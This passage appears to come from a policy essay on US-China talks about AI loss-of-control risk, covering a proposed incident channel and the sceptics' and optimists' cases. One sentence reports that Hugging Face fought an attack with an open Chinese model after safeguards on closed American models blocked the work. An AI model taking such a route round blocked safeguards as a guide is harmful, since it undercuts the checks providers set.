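China also has aims in these talks unrelated to loss of control. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and offered it to poorer countries as a way to share in AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that nobody should use safety as a pretext for denying others the technology. The Hugging Face attack gave this argument some support. The company's head, Clément Delangue,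 said that his team had to defend itself with an open Chinese model after the safeguards on closed American models blocked the work.

### Whether Beijing can be persuaded

Bill Drexel, an American analyst of Chinese technology, is sceptical of talks between the governments. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, he and Hannah Kelley argued that China's habit of taking technological risks and mishandling disasters made an AI catastrophe there especially likely. If they are right, the incident channel depends on the kind of candour that Chinese officials have found hardest. The economist and blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful, and says in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, from September 2026, that Beijing can be persuaded of the danger.

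The 2024 record mostly supports the sceptics. China used the Geneva meeting to complain about export controls, and no second meeting followed. The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 suggest that any hotline might go unanswered too. In the two and a half years after Geneva, China gave up nothing. It made a promise about nuclear weapons that it had no wish to break, and accepted a dialogue with no agenda beyond "risks and benefits".

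The events of September fit the sceptics' view less well. The Americans proposed an incident channel, and within a week China had agreed to it in writing. The Chinese text specifies the month of the next exchange. Agreeing required China to give up nothing, as sceptics might reply, but Chinese officials could have stalled as they did in 2024, or demanded looser chip controls first. They put the channel in a published list that the Party's press can present as an achievement, so abandoning it would be mildly embarrassing.

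Smith can point out that Chinese statements have grown blunter, from "human control" in 2023 to human survival in *Qiushi* in 2026. It is harder to show that diplomacy caused the change. Chinese scientists have warned about loss of control for years, and the events of 2026 were alarming enough to change minds in Beijing on their own. A Chinese official could also agree with the whole *Qiushi* article and conclude that China must catch up faster to avoid depending on American caution, and many American officials have reasoned the same way about China.

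Washington has hardly tried to persuade Beijing to slow down. In public, Bessent has asked China only for warnings of accidents and an exchange of testing methods, and Trump has said that the United States will not slow down. A request for restraint would be credible only if it applied to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to DeepSeek, and no American official has made such a request. People who say China would refuse limits are therefore predicting its response, and most of them have never made the Chinese government an offer.

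Two smaller steps would test both views. The United States could send Beijing a draft definition of an incident, with a named office and a weekly test message, and time the reply. It could also report the next serious accident at an American company before Beijing learned of it from another source, then watch whether China ever reported one of its own. A Chinese report of an embarrassing failure that no foreigner could have discovered would be much better evidence for Smith's view than another article in *Qiushi*. If American intelligence learned of accidents at Chinese laboratories that China had not reported through the channel, Drexel would have the better case.
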